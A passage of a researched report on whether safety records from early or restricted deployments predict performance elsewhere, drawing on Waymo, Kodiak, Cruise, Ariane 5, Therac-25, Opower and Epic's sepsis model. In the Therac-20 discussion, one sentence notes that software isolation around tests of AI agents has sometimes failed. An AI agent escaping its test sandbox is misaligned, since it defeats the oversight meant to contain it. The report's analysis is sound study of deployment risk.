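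Cities have responded differently. In 2017, San Francisco limited the number of robots and where they could operate, and Toronto banned them from sidewalks in 2021. Chicago let companies operate them under a pilot program, and in November 2025 residents began a petition asking the city to pause the program and release data on safety and accessibility.

A robot weighing tens of kilograms is far less likely to kill someone than a truck is, which is a good reason to allow it in public places earlier. But on sidewalks it comes closer to pedestrians than road vehicles usually do, including blind people and wheelchair users who need the full width of a ramp. Even a long record of campus operation may include very few such encounters, and the company will learn from them only if it records obstruction as a failure.

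### Does autonomy graduate?

These histories give little support to the claim that autonomous vehicles move from private sites to public streets. Google began the project that became Waymo on public roads in California in 2009, with safety drivers, and used private tracks to test staged scenarios. Aurora and Kodiak also developed their driving systems mainly on highways, and Starship began on sidewalks. Volvo used different driving systems for the quarry and the highway, and the ParkShuttle needed new vehicles to operate outside its dedicated lane.

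Most driverless mining trucks have never left the mine. This is weak evidence against the idea that autonomous vehicles move from private sites to public streets, because the largest trucks are far too big for public roads and mining companies, which only set out to automate their haul roads, have no reason to take them there.

The modern autonomous vehicle industry grew partly out of contests that DARPA, the US defense research agency, held in the desert in 2004 and 2005 and on a closed air base in 2007. Several engineers from those contests went on to lead Google's self-driving car project, and one of them, Chris Urmson, later co-founded Aurora. People and methods moved from closed courses to public roads, but the contest vehicles and their safety records did not.

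Kodiak's experience also supports the narrower claim that an enclosed site can be a sensible place to remove the driver even when it is a poor place for software to learn to drive. The company developed its software on highways but first ran it without anyone in the cab in an oilfield. The low speeds there limited the harm a mistake could do, and the absence of a driver revealed which jobs the driver had been doing.

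Evidence on whether success at private sites predicts success on public streets is thin, partly because companies choose when to make the move. A company that doubts its vehicle will usually delay, so dangerous systems that never leave the site are missing from street crash data. Companies that do move tend to choose easy routes, good weather and friendly authorities. Firms that fail may leave behind a bankruptcy notice and a few press stories, but rarely a usable log of near misses. These effects make private-site success look like a better predictor than it is.

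The systems also change during deployment. Tank Transport reported in 2025 that the Permian trucks used Kodiak's sixth-generation hardware. By December 2026 Kodiak had a seventh generation with nearly 50% more computing power, so some of the 58,000 hours were logged on older hardware. No company has used a comparison group, so nobody can separate the effect of the private-site stage from the effects of new hardware, new software and more money.

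### What carries over and what does not

Hardware durability is the easiest to transfer from private sites to public roads. Sensors that survive months of dust, heat and vibration in the Permian Basin are less likely to fail on a smooth highway. Kodiak has used the oilfield data to plan maintenance before parts break, and Bigelow describes field crews that service the trucks between runs. Long trips at highway speed wear out tires, brakes and bearings differently, so engineers still need some highway data.

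According to MarketBeat, Burnette also expected Kodiak's experience with oilfield customers to help in long-haul service. He said it had taught the company how customers use a driverless truck, how its interfaces should work and what daily operation requires. These lessons reduce the chance that a technician misreads a status light or sends out a truck with a dirty sensor, but they do not show that the truck drives safely.

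Remote operation methods used on private sites only partly carry over to public roads. The staff, radio links and procedures for helping a stuck truck are similar in both settings. However, a truck at 75 miles per hour covers about 34 meters every second, so the software has to handle an emergency before a remote operator can understand it. At a typical firm braking rate of 3 meters per second squared, a truck needs about 187 meters to stop from 75 miles per hour, 25 times the 7.5 meters it needs from 15. Its sensors therefore have to identify hazards from much farther away. A truck that stops after a fault may also become a hazard for the traffic behind it.

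The ability to predict what strangers will do transfers least from private sites to public roads. Kodiak divides its risk into situations whose frequency per mile can be measured, such as meeting a stationary vehicle in the truck's lane, and estimates how well the system handles each. This resembles the reweighting that Popov and Pearl recommend. Oilfield driving can provide failure rates for braking on a rough surface or avoiding an animal, but little data on drivers who cut across two lanes to reach an exit, because that rarely happens on a lease road at 15 miles per hour.

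Local law requires tasks unrelated to driving skill. American truck drivers have to set out reflective triangles when they stop on a highway, but a driverless truck has no one aboard to do this. In October 2025 the US Department of Transportation issued a waiver that lets operators of driverless trucks use flashing beacons instead. By the end of that year, 24 states had laws that explicitly allowed driverless trucks, though their requirements for insurance and for dealing with the emergency services differed.

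Emergency scenes combine all these problems. Under Kodiak Robotics' *First Responder Interaction Plan*, a truck that detects lights and a siren behind it turns on its flashers, pulls onto the right shoulder and stops. The officer is then supposed to check that the beacons are flashing, approach from the passenger side and call the number on the window. A switch on the outside of the cab can keep a stopped truck from driving off, which helps prevent an unexpected restart like the one that endangered two workers at an Australian mine in 2019.

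On a private site, the operator can teach this routine to everyone before they enter, but the officer on Interstate 45 may be reading the instructions for the first time, at night, beside moving traffic. Kodiak can test the truck's part in the encounter on a closed track, but it cannot control whether the officer knows what to do.

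## Robotaxis expanding city by city

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has launched its robotaxi service in one American city after another. Each launch tests whether the safety record from earlier cities holds in a new one. The results are easier to interpret than those from private sites because Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human at the wheel.

### From suburban Phoenix to fifteen cities

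Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Atlanta followed in 2025. The Phoenix service began in suburbs with wide streets and dry weather, while San Francisco has steep hills, fog and crowds of pedestrians.

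Waymo also works in stages within each city. It tests on closed courses, then in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). At first a specialist sits behind the wheel. Employees then ride without a specialist, followed by people from a waiting list and finally anyone with the app. In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list between February and August 2026 before opening the service to everyone.

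Robotaxi services usually add airports and freeways later. Waymo began serving a rail station at Phoenix's airport in 2022 and added San Antonio's airport in October 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It began public freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025.

Waymo then expanded faster. It served five cities in late 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in early September 2026. Service in Las Vegas opened on September 14. Herger (2026) counted it as the 16th metropolitan area in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, but Compton's total makes it the 15th, and Paoletto also gave a total of 15 in November.

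Waymo took two years to expand from Phoenix to San Francisco. In the four newest cities, it went from announcing driverless rides for employees to carrying the public in about two months. Moving this quickly is reasonable only if most of the safety evidence from earlier cities applies to new ones.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with no human driver or safety operator in the car. It reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Based on its figures, that works out to 183 such crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers.

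Waymo estimates the human figure from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It excludes freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. It then multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.47 to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%.

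The last step adjusts for where the cars drive. Waymo divides each area into small map cells and calculates

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in a cell × human crash rate in that cell)

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives 60% of its miles downtown, the right benchmark for its cars is 4.4. A Waymo rate of 1.1 would then be 75% below the benchmark, but only 61% below the unadjusted average.

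Waymo's human benchmark can't account for the higher crash rates late at night because the traffic data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this. In that study, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. Quartz reported that critics have called for more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its research partners.

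### Whether the advantage held in later cities

The table covers injury crashes through June 2026. The crash counts are Waymo's published crash rates multiplied by its published miles, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Area and launch year | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Reduction |
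|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2020 | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | 71% (62–78%) |
| San Francisco, 2022 | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | 90% (87–93%) |
| Los Angeles, 2023 | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | 65% (55–74%) |
| Austin, 2024 | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | 84% (71–92%) |
| Atlanta, 2025 | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | 87% (74–95%) |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes did not shrink as it moved to later cities. In the first three, its cars had 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. That rate predicted about 20 in Austin and Atlanta combined, close to the actual 18. Human drivers would have had about 124, according to the benchmark.

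Waymo's rate varies little across the five cities. If the underlying rate were the same in all five, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The human rate, however, is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and this accounts for most of the differences between the percentages.

One possible explanation is that Waymo's cars avoid many of the crashes that make dense cities dangerous for human drivers. They had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A city with an unusually high share of rear-end crashes might therefore benefit less.

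Waymo acknowledges that people may report injuries more readily in some cities than in others. Airbag deployments are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone complaining of pain. The human airbag rate varies less between the cities than the injury rate, and Waymo's reductions in airbag deployments range from 77% in Phoenix and Los Angeles to 92% in Atlanta. The size of the injury advantage in each city is therefore uncertain, but the advantage itself is unlikely to be an artifact of reporting.

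Early results from a new city can change quickly. Waymo reported a 79% reduction in injury crashes in Austin through March 2026 and an 84% reduction through June, because the total stayed at 11 while its cars drove another 5.3 million miles. The overall figure has been much steadier. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found an 80% reduction after only 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

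### The insurance institute's study

IIHS also found that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. Its July 2026 study used the crash reports that driverless car companies filed with the road safety regulator NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents with the automation off, leaving 736 crashes on public roads. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had deployed, for example, but not if someone had complained of pain but left the scene.

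Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles without a human driver, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between about 59% and 75%.

This is lower than Waymo's 82% mainly because IIHS counted many crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, it found an 81% reduction. The early Waymo study similarly found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer crashes reported to police. Waymo's advantage seems to be larger for more serious crashes.

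To account for unreported human crashes, IIHS left out Waymo crashes that people probably wouldn't have reported, while Waymo raised the human injury rate. The IIHS study also ends in 2024, before Waymo had driven most of its miles.

The city results differ more. IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where it had little data. Waymo's figure for San Francisco is much higher, at 90%. Part of this gap may come from minor collisions in heavy traffic and from Waymo's adjustment for the neighborhoods where its cars drive most.

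The IIHS study is an independent analysis, but its data come from Waymo. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report their mileage or whether a human was driving. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

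Even Waymo's published mileage doesn't always match the period a researcher wants to study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) had to estimate the mileage corresponding to one set of federal crash reports. Depending on the estimate, Waymo had between 4.8 and 6.3 reported crashes of any kind per million miles.

### School buses

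American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

An August 2025 software update caused the problem by changing how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off.

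Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles before most of its cars received this update, so its earlier record did not show the fault. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after media reports. By November, the Austin school district had listed 19 incidents, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo reported no collisions.

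The fix did not end the problem. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while students were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transportation accident investigator, describes this exchange and notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

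In this case the car had stopped correctly, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. A duty officer made a similar mistake before one of the bus collisions at Hong Kong's airport. Testing the car's software alone would not have revealed this weakness.

### Floods and closed freeway lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As a temporary remedy, the company stopped them from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding.

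About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas (SFist, 2026). None of the four was among Waymo's first three cities, and all get much more rain than Phoenix or Los Angeles. In acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

Waymo's cars also had trouble with construction zones on freeways. In April 2026, they drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to software that either failed to recognize the construction zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo halted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume on June 25.

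The problem came back, and Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway. The California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

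Waymo then stopped freeway service everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. By November 30, it still had no final fix for the closed-lane problem. A second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had corrected that fault with a software update before filing the recall.

The ban sent Waymo back to an earlier stage on one type of road, while its cars kept running on city streets. The DMV has said it will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. That may be hard to demonstrate, since the June update had seemed to work for three months.

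### A power cut and a child near a school

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that they piled up, and some cars sat blocking intersections. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It suspended service and later updated the software to give cars information about regional power cuts.

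The 3/n rule does not hold in a power cut, because one event affects many cars at once and they all need help from the same staff. A company could complete millions of ordinary trips without finding out how its remote support copes with such an event. California's 2026 rules set new standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

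On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during student drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact and, based on its model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. An impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14.

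But the comparison assumes the human driver would also have been going 17 miles per hour. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have slowed earlier. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school drop-off. Fast braking and anticipating danger are separate abilities, and Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries (7 crashes, compared with about 93 for human drivers) does not measure them separately.

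### Why the average misses rare failures

The school bus and freeway failures hardly affect Waymo's injury rate. Nobody was hurt in the 24 incidents in closed freeway lanes, and the comparison excludes freeways. If one of the school bus incidents had injured a child, the total would have risen from 183 crashes to 184, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that the incidents posed little danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each time a car entered a construction zone it had a 1% chance of killing a worker. The chance of no deaths in 24 entries would still be about 79%.

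Waymo could reply that the average matters most, because it covers the ordinary crashes that cause most injuries, and that human drivers pass school buses too. This is a strong argument against withdrawing the service but a much weaker one for leaving a known fault in place, especially since the same software runs in thousands of cars and a growing fleet will meet the same situation more often.

The pattern arises because some driving situations are much more common than others. Turning cars, cyclists and people crossing the street are common in every city, so Waymo had plenty of experience with them before reaching Atlanta. Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes were rare or absent in its early driving, so its good average safety record was weak evidence of how it would handle them. A company can therefore have good reason to expect a low injury rate in its next city and still need to test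 separately for hazards that are more common there.

### Deaths and the cities without data

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. It reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, which works out to three crashes where human drivers would be expected to have about 58. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

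At most three of the crashes Waymo counted in this category were therefore fatal. Even if none were, 271.3 million miles would rule out only rates above about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, close to the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If all three were fatal, the upper limit would be about 2.9. Waymo's cars may well be much less deadly than human drivers, but they have not yet driven enough miles to show it.

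The evidence on severe crashes is even weaker in individual cities. Waymo has had none in Atlanta, which it reports as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none over the same distance. By the 3/n rule, Waymo needs to drive about 14 million miles there without a severe crash to show that it is better than human drivers, and by June it had driven 8.6 million.

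Ten of Waymo's fifteen cities, including Dallas, Houston, Nashville and Denver, do not yet appear in its comparison with human drivers. A few million miles in each should be enough to show whether Waymo's lower injury rate holds there, but in some of them Waymo will also be testing new equipment. The Las Vegas fleet consists mainly of a newer vehicle, the Ojai, while most of the published record comes from older cars. Denver also has snowy winters, and neither Waymo's record nor its human benchmark includes appreciable snowfall.

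## Cases in which early success misled

Waymo's figures include almost no driving in snow, and any reader can see that gap. In several well-investigated failures, engineers or regulators did not notice a similar gap in their evidence until something went wrong.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Its inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement, was almost the same as the one that flew on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to part of this system's software that Ariane 5 did not need.

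One part of the software aligned the inertial reference unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff, so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its engineers kept the feature, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

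The software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the value could not exceed that limit in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and after about 37 seconds the value exceeded the limit. The conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required.

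The rocket carried a backup unit, but it ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then received diagnostic data from the failed primary unit, treated it as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

A hundred more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because the value would have stayed within range on all of them. Ariane 5's new trajectory broke the assumption that past and future conditions have the same distribution, and engineers could have calculated the effect in advance.

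The Ariane 5 project's partners agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the specification for its inertial reference unit, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause a data conversion error. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they believed the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

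Simulations of the whole flight could also have exposed the fault. But in 1992 the engineers decided to use a software model instead of the real unit, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified. The Board accepted their technical reasons but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

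The backup did not help because it had the same design fault as the main unit. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, in which one unit breaks and the other keeps working.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) found in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that its software included routines from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. AECL and a French partner had built both by adding a computer to older machines that could work without one. Both kept the older machines' hardware interlocks, physical devices that block the beam when something is wrong. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections.

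A cancer center in Tyler, Texas, used its Therac-25 for two years and treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She made the correction within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets, so one part of the software missed it and left the beam set for X-rays, while another part positioned the equipment for electrons.

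The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, stopped during a treatment, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose reading that was too low. Because the machine often paused for minor reasons, the operator pressed a key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads. According to later simulations, he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months later.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The center put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later it overdosed a second patient, who died within three weeks. The center's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the malfunction, and found that it depended on how fast she edited the data on the screen.

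The center's two years without an overdose were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the 3/n rule, 500 patients without an overdose rule out only rates above about 1 in 170. The operator had also become faster with practice, which probably made the dangerous sequence of keystrokes more common. The mix of scenarios can change this way even when the machine and the building stay the same.

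The same fault had been in the Therac-20 all along. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the Tyler accidents and investigated the Therac-20 that his center used for teaching. Whenever a new class of students started, fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen triggered the fault. Separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so Leveson and Turner call the error "just a nuisance" on that machine.

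The Therac-20's tripped fuses were evidence that its software was unsafe, but for years nobody knew what they meant, and a count of injuries alone would have made the software look safe. A mine's site protections can hide a truck's weaknesses in the same way, as can the software isolation around tests of AI agents, which has sometimes failed. An operator can reduce this problem by recording how often each protection has to act and whether the machine would have coped without it. For example, if a truck brakes because a pickup broadcast its position by radio, the mine could check whether the truck's own sensors had also detected the pickup.

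AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors, so it could not have found the fault. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced such errors. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. The company's quality assurance manager later described the software's testing as 2,700 hours of use, far too little to support that estimate.

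Leveson and Turner concluded that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". Software with a long safe record may therefore need a new safety analysis when engineers put it into a different machine. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written about 30 years after the accidents, Leveson noted that software often also controls the hardware backups that machines still have.

### Cruise's permits in San Francisco

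Two California agencies decided how fast Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could expand. The DMV judged whether Cruise's cars could drive safely on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated its passenger service. In June 2022 the CPUC allowed Cruise to charge for rides in a fleet of 30 cars with no safety driver. The cars could use selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, but not in heavy rain or fog.

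In August 2023, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) opened the whole city to Cruise's paid service at all hours and at up to 35 miles per hour, with no limit on the number of cars. The commissioners noted that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its permit, none of which injured anyone. Their rules required Cruise to supply a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan and show that the DMV had approved its operational design domain, but they did not require any particular level of past performance.

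San Francisco's transport agencies objected, citing their count of 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, reported through 911 calls over about seven months of 2022. Most involved Cruise. The agencies also described cars that ran over a fire hose and got in the way of emergency crews. They wanted the fleet to grow in fixed steps and Cruise to be kept out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours.

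From an estimated 790,000 miles of driving, the agencies also calculated that Cruise's injury crash rate was much higher than human drivers'. The CPUC rejected this calculation partly because the distance was so short. The criticism was fair, but it also applied to the record that the commissioners found encouraging. At the American injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about a 54% chance of covering 790,000 miles without a reported injury.

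### The crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody aboard. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She was badly hurt but survived.

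Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The software lost track of the pedestrian before the impact and then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it began a maneuver meant to get the car out of traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car's estimate of its own location was also wrong.

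A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognize them. The car stopped because one of its wheels was spinning, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

Cruise emphasized that the other driver had caused the crash. Koopman agrees that that driver behaved badly but argues that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the woman by braking as soon as she was thrown back into its lane. The car had sped up while she was crossing the lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

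The pullover was a version of the safe stop that defines a level 4 system. Koopman suspects that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because of complaints about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, the company's response to a common, visible problem from its early stages made a rare one much worse.

Cruise's permits had gradually expanded where, when and how fast its cars could drive. None of these steps tested what a car would do after hitting someone. The car in the crash was traveling at less than 20 miles per hour, well under the first stage's speed limit. Even before August, Cruise was allowed to run unpaid driverless rides across the city at any hour. The August decision therefore did not create the fault, and another year at the earlier stage might not have revealed it.

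Cruise (2024) described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about an 18% chance of going that far without injuring a pedestrian, so the record was decent but not remarkable. Because the cars had not injured a pedestrian before, they had little or no experience of deciding what to do with an injured person underneath them. Miles with a safety driver could not have provided that experience, since the driver would have taken over after a collision. Cruise could have tested the situation directly by putting a dummy under a car on a closed track.

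### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in an online chat that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day, but nobody mentioned it in the meetings with the DMV or NHTSA.

The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that Cruise had shown it footage that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded instead that Cruise staff had played or tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". The firm thought a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly.

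The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. It blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, among other failings. But the firm was working for both Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. The company included it in a third report on November 2, along with a recall of 950 vehicles. By then the DMV had suspended its driverless permits. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

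Cruise's earlier record also influenced how it reacted to the crash. Vogt kept the fleet running, and Koopman reports that he justified this by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall safety record. Like Waymo's average, that record was weak evidence about rare failures. Regulators depend on companies to report what goes wrong, so Cruise's silence left them without the main fact they needed to decide whether its cars should stay on the road.

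### When the first sites are the best ones

Accidents like these show that a good record can mislead, but they do not measure how much results usually change from one site to the next. Measuring this takes many trials of the same program in different places. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines a rare example, a program in which the company Opower mailed people reports comparing their energy use with their neighbors'. By February 2013, Opower had run the program in 111 randomized trials with 58 electric utilities, covering 8.6 million households.

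Allcott used the first ten trials to predict the results of the next 101. The predictions should have been fairly accurate, because those ten trials covered 508,000 households around the country and he could adjust for many differences between those households and later ones. They still overstated the savings by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of energy use, which is between a fifth and a third of the roughly 2% savings that press reports attributed to the program at the time. If utilities had adopted the program nationwide, the shortfall would have been worth $560 million to $920 million in electricity.

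This is partly because utilities started with the households that used the most energy, which had the most to save, and later expanded to others. The utilities that joined early also tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded areas, where people responded more strongly to the reports. In an even earlier experiment with about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, the effects were three to six times as large as those in Opower's first ten trials.

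It made sense for Opower and the utilities to start in the most promising places, but it would be a mistake to treat those places as typical. Researchers can adjust for income or energy use if they have the data, but Allcott found signs that early sites also differed in ways he could not observe. He concluded that even 111 trials might not be enough for an unbiased national forecast.

Medicine has had the same problem. In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck was fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. But the trials had admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Allcott cites later research that found significantly higher death rates at other hospitals, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

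Waymo's expansion from Phoenix shows that easy first sites do not always lead to disappointment later. Allcott notes that early results can also understate later ones, for example when the first organizations to try a new program already have so many effective programs that another adds little.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a maker of electronic health record systems, sold hospitals a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published an independent test. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

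The researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic's fact sheet listed 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63% (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic disputed the study.

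Using the tool at a new hospital may explain only part of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used a definition they considered more meaningful for patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

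The researchers also did not count alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in to treat the patient. Such alerts don't help anyone, but they can raise a model's score by giving it credit for the doctors' own judgment.

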